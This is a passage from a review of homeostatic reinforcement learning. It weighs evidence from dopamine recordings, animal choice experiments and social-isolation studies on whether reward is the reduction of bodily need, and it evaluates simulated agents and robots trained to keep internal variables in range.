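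Licking may confound these results, because the mice licked more for the liquid they needed and licking correlated with the dopamine signal in every phase. Ozawa and colleagues acknowledge that dopamine may partly reflect the intensity of the behaviour. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* compared trials in which thirsty mice received water with trials in which they licked similarly but received none. Dopamine differed between these trials, which suggests that it signals reward as well as movement. Water also evoked much less dopamine when the mice were sated.

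Ozawa and colleagues then simulated six combinations of need and liquid, using separate variables for water and sodium. The simulated prediction errors changed in the same direction as the recordings. For the thirsty agent, they were largest for water, smaller for weak salt solution and negative for strong salt solution.

The drive function does not guarantee this result. Suppose n = 4 and m = 3, and a mouse is 10 units short of water with its sodium at the set point. A drop that supplies one unit of water gives a reward of 2.82. Adding two units of sodium to the drop lowers the reward only to 2.81, because the fourth power makes small deviations add very little to the drive. But if thirst has also left the mouse with 10 units too much sodium, the salty drop gives a reward of −3.0. The second case is more realistic, because dehydration concentrates sodium in the blood. The sign of the predicted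 response therefore depends on how the modeller represents thirst and scales the two variables.

### Cues for food and water

In *Thirst recruits phasic dopamine signaling through subfornical organ neurons*, Hsu, Bazzino and colleagues (2020) used fibre photometry to record dopamine neurons in rats during a cue that predicted water. Thirst strengthened the response to the cue, but hunger did not. Angiotensin II, a hormone that causes thirst, had a similar effect in rats that were not dehydrated. Activating and inhibiting neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain region that detects dehydration, changed the response in opposite directions.

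In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained 11 mice with one tone that signalled food and another that signalled water. After a night without food, the mice earned the reward on 68 per cent of food trials and 29 per cent of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 70 per cent of water trials and 28 per cent of food trials. Dopamine responses to the tones also depended on need. In thirsty mice, they peaked at 8.4 standard deviations above baseline for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, the peaks were 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone.

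These responses changed with need much faster than a single stored value should. However, each test session had 50 trials, so the mice could have relearned some of the values during the session. The response to the first tone of a session, before the mouse had received any reward in its new state, would be a better test.

Mamaligas and colleagues also recorded from individual dopamine neurons and found that 62 per cent responded to both tones in thirsty mice and 72 per cent in hungry mice. This counts against a strict version of the Reward Bases model in which each neuron handles one need, but not against a version in which neurons carry mixed signals. Grove and colleagues found that largely separate groups of neurons responded to the later effects of food and water, so the brain may combine needs when it predicts a reward and separate them when the reward takes effect in the body.

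In another experiment, Mamaligas and colleagues used a drug to activate hunger-promoting neurons in fed mice. The table gives the average peak response per neuron, in standard deviations.

| State of the mice | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Food-deprived | 3.62 | 1.57 |
| Fed, hunger neurons activated | 6.05 | 1.45 |

Activating these neurons more than doubled the response to the food tone, although the mice had no energy deficit. Together with the hormone result from Hsu and colleagues, this suggests that dopamine neurons follow the brain's signal of need rather than the need itself. Food deprivation raised the average response only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. It more clearly increased the share of neurons that responded to the food tone, from 45 to 84 per cent.

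The last column is relevant to whether needs compete. Drive difference implies that hunger should lower the value of water, while multiplication implies no change. The response to the water tone was 19 per cent lower in food-deprived mice than in fed mice, and 25 per cent lower when the hunger neurons were active, but the second difference was not significant and may be noise. The first row is harder for drive difference to explain, because it implies that a fed and watered mouse should find both rewards slightly punishing, yet both tones raised dopamine. The mice may still have had small deficits, or they may have kept some of the value they had learned when deprived.

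### Whether the relief of thirst releases dopamine

Ozawa and colleagues cite experiments in which inhibiting the thirst-promoting neurons of the subfornical organ neither activated dopamine neurons nor released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Activating neurons that signal the end of thirst did not directly affect dopamine either. If the brain measured drive directly and treated every fall in it as reward, silencing the thirst neurons should have released dopamine. Thirst appears to be necessary for water to evoke dopamine, but relieving thirst is not enough to evoke it.

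Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 model can accommodate this result, because an animal that tastes nothing expects no drive reduction. The result is a problem for the alternative view that reward is a fall in the brain's estimate of drive, since silencing the neurons should lower that estimate.

Relief can still reinforce behaviour. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* found that activity in thirst neurons is unpleasant and that animals learn to end it. Some of the brain's learning from relief may therefore happen without a burst of dopamine. If so, dopamine recordings alone cannot show whether drive reduction is rewarding.

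Unlike thirst, hunger seems to have an effect that lasts after its neural signal stops. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that activating hunger neurons before food was available made mice eat more after the stimulation ended. When thirst neurons were stimulated, mice licked 508 times, compared with 3 times for controls, but an hour of stimulation before they had access to water had no effect on later drinking. The drive function depends only on the present state, so it fits the thirst result but does not include hunger's lasting effect.

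### Choices that depend on past hunger

In *Energetic State During Learning Affects Foraging Choices in Starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik let starlings learn about one food source when hungry and another when they had already eaten. When later offered both, the birds preferred the source they had met when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer found the same pattern in desert locusts in 2006.

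A learner that stores drive reduction should behave this way. Suppose each source gives two units of food, and the bird is 10 units short when it learns about the first and 4 units short when it learns about the second. The stored values are then 5.5 and 3.8, and the bird prefers the first source in any later state. If γ = 0.9 per step, it should still prefer the first source when the delay is three steps longer, but not four. In 2005 Pompilio and Kacelnik found that starlings sometimes preferred a longer delay to food over a shorter one because of their past hunger.

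The experiments are evidence against a purely model-based learner, the kind that Keramati and Gutkin used to simulate thirsty animals. Such a learner would calculate that both sources provide the same food and value them equally. The experiments are also evidence against a learner that keeps separate values for each internal state and does not generalise between states. When fed, that learner would have a learned value only for the source it had encountered when fed, and should choose that source.

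These results are evidence against the vigour hypothesis, unless birds also learn to respond faster to the source they met when hungry and keep this habit later. They don't distinguish drive difference from multiplication. If need multiplied reward during learning, the stored values would be 10 × 2 = 20 for the source met when hungry and 4 × 2 = 8 for the other, which gives the same preference. An experimenter could test between the two models by using portions much larger than the smaller deficit. Under drive difference, the preference for the source met when hungry should then grow sharply, because the same portion would have been punishing when the bird was nearly full.

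### Virtual starvation and real hunger

Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, tested people in a foraging game. Players lost energy points over time and starved if they reached zero. They repeatedly chose between two environments that offered different chances of gaining points. Their choices depended on both the probability of starving and how much energy they could expect to have at the end. In a statistical comparison, a model with these two factors fit the choices better than economic models based on features such as the average and spread of the outcomes.

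People made similar choices when Korn and Bach presented the same odds as casino lotteries, so the results don't depend on bodily need. The game had a lower limit rather than a set point, since extra energy was never harmful. The results therefore support the idea that people protect themselves against a fatal lower limit, but they don't test whether reward is a reduction in distance from a target. In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (2018), Korn and Bach found that players relied mainly on a simple rule and partly on the best possible policy, whereas the theorem that seeking reward keeps the body stable concerns only the best policy.

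Real deprivation can test the drive function's curvature. With n = 4 and m = 3, an animal should avoid risk at every deficit, but be more willing to accept the same gamble when the deficit is large. At a deficit of 10, an even chance of four units or nothing is worth the same as a certain 1.92 units. At a deficit of 4, it is worth only 1.62.

The evidence is inconsistent. Symmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making Under Risk in Humans*, found that a meal changed people's choices between monetary lotteries in a direction the researchers considered consistent with animals taking more risks when hungry. But Yamada and colleagues (2013), in *Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*, found that monkeys choosing between water gambles became more averse to risk as they got thirstier. The monkey experiment tests the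 model more directly because the reward relieved the deficit, and its result contradicts the drive function with these exponents.

Hunger can also affect learning about rewards that do not relieve it. In *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (2021), van Swieten and colleagues found that hungry people relied more on simple learning from reward in a game that did not involve food, and performed better overall. A general increase in alertness or motivation might explain this, which is closer to Hull's idea that any drive energises behaviour. The effect would not occur if hunger multiplied only the value of food, nor would it follow from the drive function, in which an unrelated need makes other outcomes less valuable.

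### Fits and rival models

Few of these studies compared the competing explanations statistically. Several showed that a homeostatic model can reproduce a result, but this is weaker evidence for the model when a simpler one might reproduce it too.

| Study | How the authors set the parameters | Rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin, 2014 | Chose values separately for each simulation and compared the results with data qualitatively | Simulated negative feedback for the cut in dose |
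| Uchida and colleagues, 2022 | Took the exponents from the 2014 paper | None |
| Duriez and colleagues, 2023 | Fitted six parameters to one preference score | None |
| Ozawa and colleagues, 2025 | Chose values for a qualitative simulation | None |
| Korn and Bach, 2015 | Fitted models to people's choices | Compared several, but not drive difference |

The salt-appetite model shows how much a successful simulation can depend on added assumptions. Uchida and colleagues reproduced the amounts of water and salt solution that mice drank when short of water, sodium, both or neither. They then simulated an experiment in which silencing certain brainstem neurons made mice drink more salt solution. They subtracted a constant from the value of drinking salt solution and removed the subtraction when the neurons were silent, so the increase in drinking followed directly from that assumption. The constant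 affected the agent's choices but not its learning, so the model combined drive difference with something close to the vigour hypothesis. They acknowledge that their model cannot switch preferences immediately, which rats did in the salt-cue experiment, and suggest that a similar term might help.

A better comparison would fit all three hypotheses to data from the same animals and penalise each for its free parameters. Drive difference needs a set point and two exponents, while multiplication needs only a set point and one scaling factor. The experiment would also need to include large portions. A 10-microlitre drop is a tiny fraction of the few millilitres a mouse drinks in a day, so drive difference and multiplication give it almost the same value.

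One design would train animals at several levels of deprivation with small, medium and excessive infusions into the mouth, each with its own cue, and then test all the cues in the same state. Under multiplication, a cue's value should rise in a straight line with the size of the infusion, and more steeply for cues learned under greater deprivation. Under drive difference, the value should rise and then fall as infusions get larger, peaking where the infusion matches the animal's deficit during training. Under vigour, deprivation during training should not affect the animals' preferences in the final test.

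## Whether all reward comes from bodily needs

Most experiments so far have used food, water or salt, which bodies clearly can run short of. The dispute is over whether the other things animals work for also relieve internal deficits. The strong claim is that every reward ultimately does. The weak claim is that some primary rewards do. A primary reward is one whose value doesn't come from predicting something else. Money and lights that signal food are compatible with both claims, because they can acquire value through learned associations with food.

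The claim that all reward comes from bodily needs was close to orthodoxy when Harlow (1958) wrote *The Nature of Love*. He described a common view among psychologists and sociologists that the basic motives were mostly hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex. On this view, an infant comes to love its mother because she relieves its hunger, thirst and pain. In a recent version of the claim, *A metabolic framework for reward*, Cohen and Atzil (2026) trace reward to savings in the body's energy budget.

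Keramati and Gutkin hold the weak claim, since they limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system. A reviewer of their 2014 paper pointed out that sexual reward therefore lies outside the model. Yoshida and colleagues also focus on basic physiological needs but mention money and social contact as possible extensions.

### Rewards without an obvious deficit

Harlow tested the standard view that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers relieve their hunger. He gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk. On the standard view, they should have preferred the wire mother when it fed them.

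In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer left a mechanical puzzle in the cages of rhesus monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys got no food for taking it apart, but they did so repeatedly and got better at it. When the experimenters later hid food in the puzzle, the monkeys made more errors. These results fit an argument Robert White made in 1959 and Robert Woodworth anticipated in 1918. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), White thought that bodily drives often interrupt an animal's exploration instead of motivating it.

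The drive function does not easily explain this behaviour. At the set point, every change in the internal state is punishing, so an agent with no current or expected deficits does best by staying still. Yet well-fed animals explore and play. A sated rat might explore because it will need water tomorrow, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest giving a homeostatic agent an extra reward for novelty to help it find resources. But the monkeys' puzzle never produced a resource, so an agent that explored only to meet later needs should eventually have lost interest in it, unless the reward for novelty was built in.

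Curiosity sometimes behaves like a need. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes an experiment in which students earned $20 a day for seeing, hearing and touching almost nothing. They were in no pain and got food when they asked for it. After four to eight hours they became increasingly unhappy and wanted stimulation of almost any kind. Some asked to hear a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. One student who needed money left for hard labour at $7 or $8 a day. Hebb thought an exploratory drive could account for these results. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article, also describes a proposed drive for sensory stimulation, which grows stronger the longer an animal goes without stimulation.

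Sex is harder to explain as the reduction of a deficit. In 1951 Fred Sheffield and colleagues reported that sexually inexperienced male rats learned to run to a receptive female even though the experimenters always separated the pair before ejaculation. The rats seemed to be working for an increase in arousal. Hebb listed this result and the appeal of saccharin among the findings that learning from other rewards cannot explain.

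The one remaining defense of drive reduction is that copulation could act like a misleading taste, an inborn signal that relief is coming. In that case, the rats should lose interest over many interrupted sessions. The University of Oregon's *Motivated Behavior* describes a later experiment in which male rats still pressed a lever for access to a female after damage to the medial preoptic area, a region near the front of the hypothalamus, left them unable to mount. This result is less useful here because the rats had learned to press the lever before the damage, so a stored value could explain their persistence.

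Electrical stimulation of the brain looks like the clearest counterexample to the claim that all reward comes from bodily needs. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly for a brief current through electrodes in the septal area and some other brain regions. The current supplies no food, water or warmth, so the claim is false if it covers everything an experimenter can make rewarding. It may still be true of natural rewards. If the brain computes drive reduction and passes the result to a learning system, current that stimulates the pathway after that computation will be rewarding whatever the animal needs.

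Keramati and Gutkin concede that physiological stability may itself be a means to reproduction, and that parents can sacrifice it for their young. The drive function can represent such a parent if it includes the offspring's deficits. With n = 4 and m = 3, suppose a bird is 4 units short of food and its chick is 10 units short. Two units of food reduce the bird's drive by 0.17 if it eats them and by 5.4 if it feeds them to the chick. Yoshida and colleagues cite a similar simulation, in which agents track one another's needs. They also cite evidence that animals help others less when short of energy, as this drive function would predict. But the chick's hunger is not a state of the parent's body, so a parent that minimizes this drive no longer keeps its own body as stable as it can.

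### Goals as set points

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) extend drive reduction to ambitions. They propose that people form set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that progress toward them is rewarding. A student who has decided to become a lawyer can then judge each choice by whether it brings that goal closer, without searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

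Money is hard to explain as the reduction of a deficit because becoming richer does not reliably reduce the desire for more. Juechems and Summerfield reply with a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. However, Henry Farber's 2015 analysis of a much larger set of trips found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. Even the original result shows a target rather than a set point, since earning $50 too much does not harm a driver the way too much salt harms a rat. Setting the drive to zero everywhere above the target would be more accurate and would remove the prediction that large rewards become punishing.

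The imaging evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Juechems and colleagues in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People considered both the size of each offer and the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that responds to value, tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, not the total number of animals. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, farther back, tracked the imbalance itself.

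These are the two quantities the theory requires, a drive and its reduction. However, the pay rule made balance profitable. Adding three lions to that zoo reduces the imbalance by 3 and raises the pay by 3, while adding three elephants leaves the pay unchanged, so someone who cared only about money would also choose the lions. The signal's independence from the total number of animals does not rule out this explanation, because an ordinary reward signal could track the gain from the latest choice. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show. A better experiment would pay a fixed amount per animal and ask people to keep the numbers equal, so that correcting the imbalance sometimes cost them money.

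The theory also has to explain where goals come from. Evolution can supply a set point for water, but not for becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are steps toward simpler needs and that others come from friends or advertising, but they say they don't know how people compute them. People can't choose a goal for the reward of reaching it, because reaching it is rewarding only after they have adopted the goal.

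Drive reduction makes it harder to explain how people choose goals. Adopting a distant goal increases the distance to the set point, so it should be punishing. Reaching the goal would not make up for this, because the later reward is discounted, just as a rat would lose overall by dehydrating itself in order to drink. If adopting a goal is not punishing, people should set themselves an endless series of easy tasks. Either way, something else must explain which goals people choose. Juechems and Summerfield do not claim that their account covers everything, and they accept that people do some things only because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

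### Company as a regulated variable

The case for a social need is much stronger. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them. The longer the isolation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards, although the effect levelled off after day five. An hour of reunion satisfied the need that had built up over five days. All six strains tested showed this rebound in social contact, but its strength varied greatly. The isolated mice were not more anxious or more interested in objects, so the rebound was specific to social contact.

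Recordings from the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, showed one group of neurons that was active during isolation and another that was active during reunion. Liu and colleagues used light to control each group:

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Activate isolation neurons in mice living in a group | The mice sought more contact and avoided the place where the stimulation occurred |
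| Activate isolation neurons before a meeting | More contact afterwards, in proportion to the length of stimulation |
| Silence isolation neurons in isolated mice | Less contact at reunion |
| Activate reunion neurons in isolated mice | Less contact at reunion |
| Activate reunion neurons in mice living in a group | No change in contact |
| Silence reunion neurons during reunion | No increase in contact |

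Mice also preferred a chamber in which the experimenters activated their reunion neurons. The last result in the table leaves a gap in the evidence, because silencing a satiety signal should prolong the rebound. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may not have reached all of these neurons, or that the brain has other ways to register satiety.

The mice sensed company mainly by touch. When a perforated divider let them hear and smell their sisters for three days without touching them, the rebound was as strong as after full isolation. Thirty trips through a cloth-lined tunnel reduced the rebound in isolated mice, but trips through a bare tunnel did not. Soft touch also quieted more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons. The cloth might meet a real need for touch, or it might falsely signal company, as saccharin's sweetness falsely signals energy. If the signal is false, its effect should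 gradually fade as the mouse learns that no companion follows.

Several features of the need for company in mice match the drive function. Isolation was unpleasant, contact released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the need for company competed with hunger. Isolated mice lost weight, and activating the isolation neurons' connections to a feeding region made mice eat less. But the effect of stimulating isolation neurons outlasted the stimulation, and the drive function cannot explain this or the similar lasting effect of hunger neurons.

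Liu and colleagues did not test whether too much company becomes punishing. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026) describes social homeostasis as regulating both the quantity and the quality of contact, which would explain why someone who seeks company one day avoids it the next. If mice regulate contact this way, a mouse should work to leave a crowded cage even when it has enough space and food. Another test of drive reduction would be to let isolated mice press a lever that silences their isolation neurons. If relief alone is rewarding, they should learn to press it even though it brings no company.

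Even if these tests succeed, they will support the strong claim only under a loose definition of "bodily need". Thirst tracks the concentration of the blood, whereas the social circuit responds to touch, and an isolated mouse is not short of any substance. Its need is a brain state that probably evolved because living in groups helped mice survive and reproduce.

### Reward as lower metabolic cost

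Cohen and Atzil instead replace the many needs with one quantity, the energy the body's responses use. In their account, dopamine raises activity throughout the body and opioids lower it. The rise in energy use, which they call metabolic effort, feels like motivation to act, and the fall, which they call metabolic relief, feels like pleasure. They measure effort as the area between the body's activity and its baseline over time. If a response raises energy use to 3 units above baseline for two minutes and then to 1 unit above baseline for another minute, the effort is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. This measure resembles the sum of drives in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, but without the discounting.

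This version of the strong claim has an advantage over one that adds a new need to explain each new reward, because energy use can be measured from the oxygen an animal consumes. It also makes riskier predictions. Play, sex and exploration all use energy, so their reward should come when the activity subsides. However, Sheffield's male rats learned to run to a female even though the experimenters removed the males while they were still aroused. Rats also learn to press a lever that stimulates their dopamine neurons. If dopamine only creates effort, they should avoid the lever, unless they learn from the relief when the stimulation ends. An experimenter could test whether they learn from relief by making the stimulation fade so slowly that the relief came long after the press.

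The proposed division of roles between dopamine and opioids is also doubtful. Cohen and Atzil cite evidence that opioids suppress feeding, including an experiment with morphine in the midbrain, but the evidence behind Keramati and Gutkin's palatability bonus shows that opioids can also increase eating. Cohen and Atzil also count a fall in body temperature among the ways that dopamine can "upregulate" the body. If cooling and warming can both count as upregulation, total energy use must be measured to tell whether a given change qualifies. The framework also involves balancing energy spent against energy gained, and a meal can raise both. Without a rule for combining the two, the framework can attribute a reward to whichever one fits the result.

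### What would count as evidence of a deficit

Hebb warned that "We must not multiply drives beyond reason". By 1955 psychologists had already proposed drives for activity, exploration and manipulation to explain behaviour that hunger, thirst, pain and sex did not.

The problem is worse than a long list of drives, because a free choice of variables makes drive reduction fit anything. Take any record of the rewards that an animal received, and choose a number C larger than its running total ever reaches. Now define

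drive = C − total reward so far

Any reward can be described as the reduction of a deficit if a theory defines a drive that falls by 1 whenever the animal gets a reward of 1, but this definition predicts nothing. A puzzle drive has the same defect if researchers infer it only from the fact that monkeys solve puzzles.

A deficit has to show itself in some other way. Going without the reward should increase the animal's desire for it, and a sufficient amount should reduce that desire. Both tests are imperfect, since tiredness and boredom can also make an animal stop. It is more convincing to find the signal that the brain uses to detect the deficit, change the signal and see the desire change with it. For the full drive function, an excess should also be punishing. The candidates differ greatly by these standards:

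| Reward | Desire grows with deprivation | Desire falls once supplied | Signal of the deficit | Excess is punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | Yes | Concentration of the blood | Hard to test |
| Company, in female mice | Yes, for up to five days | Yes, within an hour | Lack of touch | Not tested |
| Sensory stimulation, in students | Yes, within a day | Not measured | Unknown | Not tested |
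| Money | No good evidence | Sometimes, but disputed | Unknown | No |

Liu and colleagues' experiments are a good model for testing other rewards. To make a similar case for curiosity, researchers would need to find neurons that become more active the longer an animal goes without novelty, and show that silencing them makes a bored animal stop exploring.

### Rewards as products of evolution

Another account starts from reproduction. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg set it out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They distinguish fitness, which measures an agent's success over its lifetime, from reward, which the agent learns from at each moment. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness in the environments that the agent may face:

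best r = the r that maximises the expected fitness of an agent that learns from r

In one of their simulations, an agent's fitness depended only on how much of its life it spent not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. A search through many reward functions found that the best ones also penalised thirst. In another simulation, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the beginning, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. This is a plausible explanation of the behaviour of Harlow's monkeys, whose ancestors may have benefited from handling objects long before it brought them food.

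On this view, homeostatic rewards are a subset of the rewards that evolution produced. They exist because animals that stayed near their set points left more offspring. Sex, novelty and the care of young can also be rewarding because they led to more offspring, even if they reduce no deficit. Brain stimulation activates the same mechanisms artificially. This view also explains why reward differs from fitness. An animal with a short life and limited foresight cannot work out which of its actions will eventually produce grandchildren.

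Evolutionary explanations of reward are easy to abuse, since someone can invent an ancestral benefit for almost any reward. Simulations limit this somewhat, because a proposed reward has to outperform its rivals in a stated environment. Juechems and Summerfield point out that saying behaviour maximises reproduction does not explain how an animal learns which actions help. It also does not predict how much a thirsty rat will value two units of water, so the drive function is still needed for that.

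The two accounts differ most clearly when reproduction damages the body. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so intensely for a few weeks that their immune systems collapse and nearly all of them die. A drive function could model this behavior if mating had a large enough weight, but the need for stability could not explain why the weight was so large.

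## Artificial agents trained only to keep internal variables in range

An artificial agent has only the needs that its designer programs, whereas researchers have to discover what an animal needs. Simulations can therefore test whether homeostatic reward is enough to produce walking, foraging and switching between needs. Most recent tests use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate values or choose actions. The networks generalise between similar inputs, so they can handle camera images and joints that move to any angle, unlike a table of Q-values, which requires an entry for every situation.

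### A body, a world and a learning algorithm

In most of these studies, the agent's body is a short list of variables that fall at a fixed rate, and the world contains resources that raise them. The agent observes its surroundings and internal state, then acts, and the learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward computed from the drive.

In the long-term nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, a simulated four-legged animal had eight motorised joints and set new torques for them at each 0.05-second step. Of its 69 inputs, 27 described its posture and joints, 40 gave the distances to the nearest red and blue food balls in different directions, and two gave its levels of red and blue nutrient. Each nutrient fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of the matching colour raised it by 0.1, enough to replace about 33 seconds of loss. An animal at its set point would starve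 in about five and a half minutes if it stopped eating. To survive a full 50-minute episode, it had to find about 90 balls of each colour.

The animal learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps, or about 87 days of simulated time. At the start the animal moved its joints at random, and it received no direct reward for walking.

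### Drop in drive or minus the drive

A designer can set the agent's reward to the drop in drive or to the negative of the current drive. For an agent that never dies, both formulas have the same best policy, but they give the learner different information. The nutrition study sets the reward to 100 times the drop in squared distance, so an animal 0.5 short of one nutrient gets 9 for eating a ball and −0.015 for a step without food. With the negative of the drive on the same scale, the reward would be about −25 on each step before the ball and −16 on each step after it. The learner would have to work out the ball's value from a long run of smaller punishments.

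This is probably part of why the drop in drive performed best when Yoshida et al. compared homeostatic rewards. An agent rewarded simply for capturing food has no reason to stop eating, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reward did not produce homeostasis in the same experiments.

The formulas also differ in how they treat death. Suppose an agent has a drive of 10, γ is 0.9, and death ends all further reward. The table gives the discounted totals for three possible futures.

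| Future | Drop in drive | Minus the drive | Minus the drive, plus 5 per step alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive falls to 5, then stays at 0 | 9.5 | −5 | 45 |
| Drive stays at 10 forever | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Agent dies at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When reward is the negative of the drive, an agent scores higher by dying immediately than by recovering quickly, because every moment of need lowers the score and death ends the losses. A bonus for staying alive fixes this only if it is large enough. With a bonus of 5, an agent whose drive stays at 10 still scores higher by dying. If reward is instead the drop in drive, the agent gains nothing by dying to escape a deficit.

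An episode can also end because time runs out. If the learner treats this like death, a reward equal to minus the drive gives the agent little reason to eat near the end, because later hunger won't reduce its total reward. Rewarding the drop in drive is equivalent to assuming the agent stays at its final drive forever, so eating remains worthwhile. Under either formula, a designer can avoid the problem by having the learner add its estimate of future reward when a time limit, rather than death, ends the episode.

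A third option is to build survival into the objective. Yoshida (2018) derived a reward from the probability of surviving many steps. Agents trained on this reward learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their internal variables, and in some environments they did so from visual input.

### Walking as a by-product of eating

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, set out to scale homeostatic agents beyond the small problems they had previously faced. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, trained agents that controlled their bodies continuously, including one that combined images with other senses. The agents learned to walk, forage and control their temperature. They needed no separate reward for reaching a place or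 moving forward, because an agent has to reach food to reduce its drive.

The claim that homeostasis was the sole objective needs qualifying, at least for the nutrition study. Yoshida and colleagues added small penalties for posture and movement to make training easier, and these add up. If the study measured angles in radians, an animal that leaned by half a radian (29 degrees) would lose about 0.8 of reward in the time that one ball lasts, while a ball that corrects a deficit of 0.1 earns only 1. The upright posture therefore came partly from the penalty for leaning.

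The nutrition study asked whether such agents also resemble animals over longer periods. Biologists test how animals compromise when their only food has the wrong balance of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of blue and red, but its food contains three units of blue for every unit of red. It can't reach both targets, and different rules tell it to stop at different points:

| Rule | Blue eaten | Red eaten |
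|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near to the target as possible | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: make the excess of one equal the shortage of the other | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: regulate blue and ignore red | 10 | 3.3 |
| Closest distance, with blue weighted 16 times as heavily | 10.1 | 3.4 |

Yoshida and colleagues trained simulated animals with separate red and blue foods. They then turned off learning and tested the animals for 8,000 steps, just under seven minutes, with the same mixture of the two foods in every ball. Across different mixtures, the animals' intake followed curves similar to those predicted by the three rules, all of which biologists have observed in locusts.

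Yoshida and colleagues used the same reward formula for all three curves and produced the differences by writing three metabolisms by hand. In the first, both nutrients simply declined between meals. In the second, the body used a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, and in the third, the level of red never changed. Biologists had already proposed substitution between nutrients to explain the equal-distance rule. The simulation shows that a walking, learning animal with the second metabolism can follow the rule, but it doesn't show that homeostatic reward predicts which rule a species will use.

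In a second experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the first metabolism and increased the weight of blue in the drive from 1:1 to 16:1. Behaviour moved from closest distance toward no interaction, as in the last row of the table. They averaged only the animals that survived and left out conditions with too few survivors, but an animal that regulates only blue can die from excess red. If a ball contains 0.08 red and 0.02 blue, replacing the 1.2 units of blue lost during the test takes 60 balls. The animal would finish with a red surplus of 3.6 units, and a surplus of 1 is fatal. The published curves therefore leave out some of the most extreme behaviour that the weights could produce.

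The animals also carried over habits from training. On mixtures rich in red, animals with the first metabolism ate more than the closest-distance rule predicts. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, which had supplied blue nutrient during training but now contained mostly red. Animals that could still learn might have stopped doing this.

### From simulation to robots

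A robot's battery charge and motor temperature are natural variables for homeostatic control. Grey Walter's early robots searched for charging stations when their batteries ran low. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 robot study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that homeostatic reinforcement learning works as a motivational system in the real world.

Training is a large obstacle for physical robots. A robot that learned as slowly as the animal in the nutrition study would need 87 days of continuous movement, and someone would have to restart it each time it ran out of charge or overheated. Designers can train the robot in simulation first, but the simulated decay rates and resource effects then have to match the real robot's. If the real battery drains faster than the simulated one, the robot may set out for the charger too late.

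### Agents that learn a model of their own body

Two studies by overlapping groups used a different algorithm, based on the continuous-time version of the theory. In a 2021 paper, Laurencon and colleagues put an agent in a closed two-dimensional room with resources at fixed points. It could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it from running and then from walking, and if it went without sleep for long enough, it could only sleep. Both kinds of fatigue were part of the internal state the agent had to regulate, so resting could reduce the drive directly.

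The agent trained two neural networks. One predicted how an action would change its body and position, and the other estimated its discounted future drive from any state. It usually chose the action with the lowest combination of predicted drive and predicted change in future drive. The designers supplied the drive function, and the agent learned from experience how its body worked.

Laurencon and colleagues defined reward as the rate at which drive falls, but their algorithm minimised the drive itself because this removed one derivative from the calculation. In effect, the reward was the negative of the drive. The agent could not escape this penalty by dying, because death did not end the simulation.

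After training, the researchers set one internal variable at a time to zero and mapped the estimated future drive across the room. The estimates were lowest near the resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. This is a good check on what the agent learned, but the researchers did not report how often it stayed healthy.

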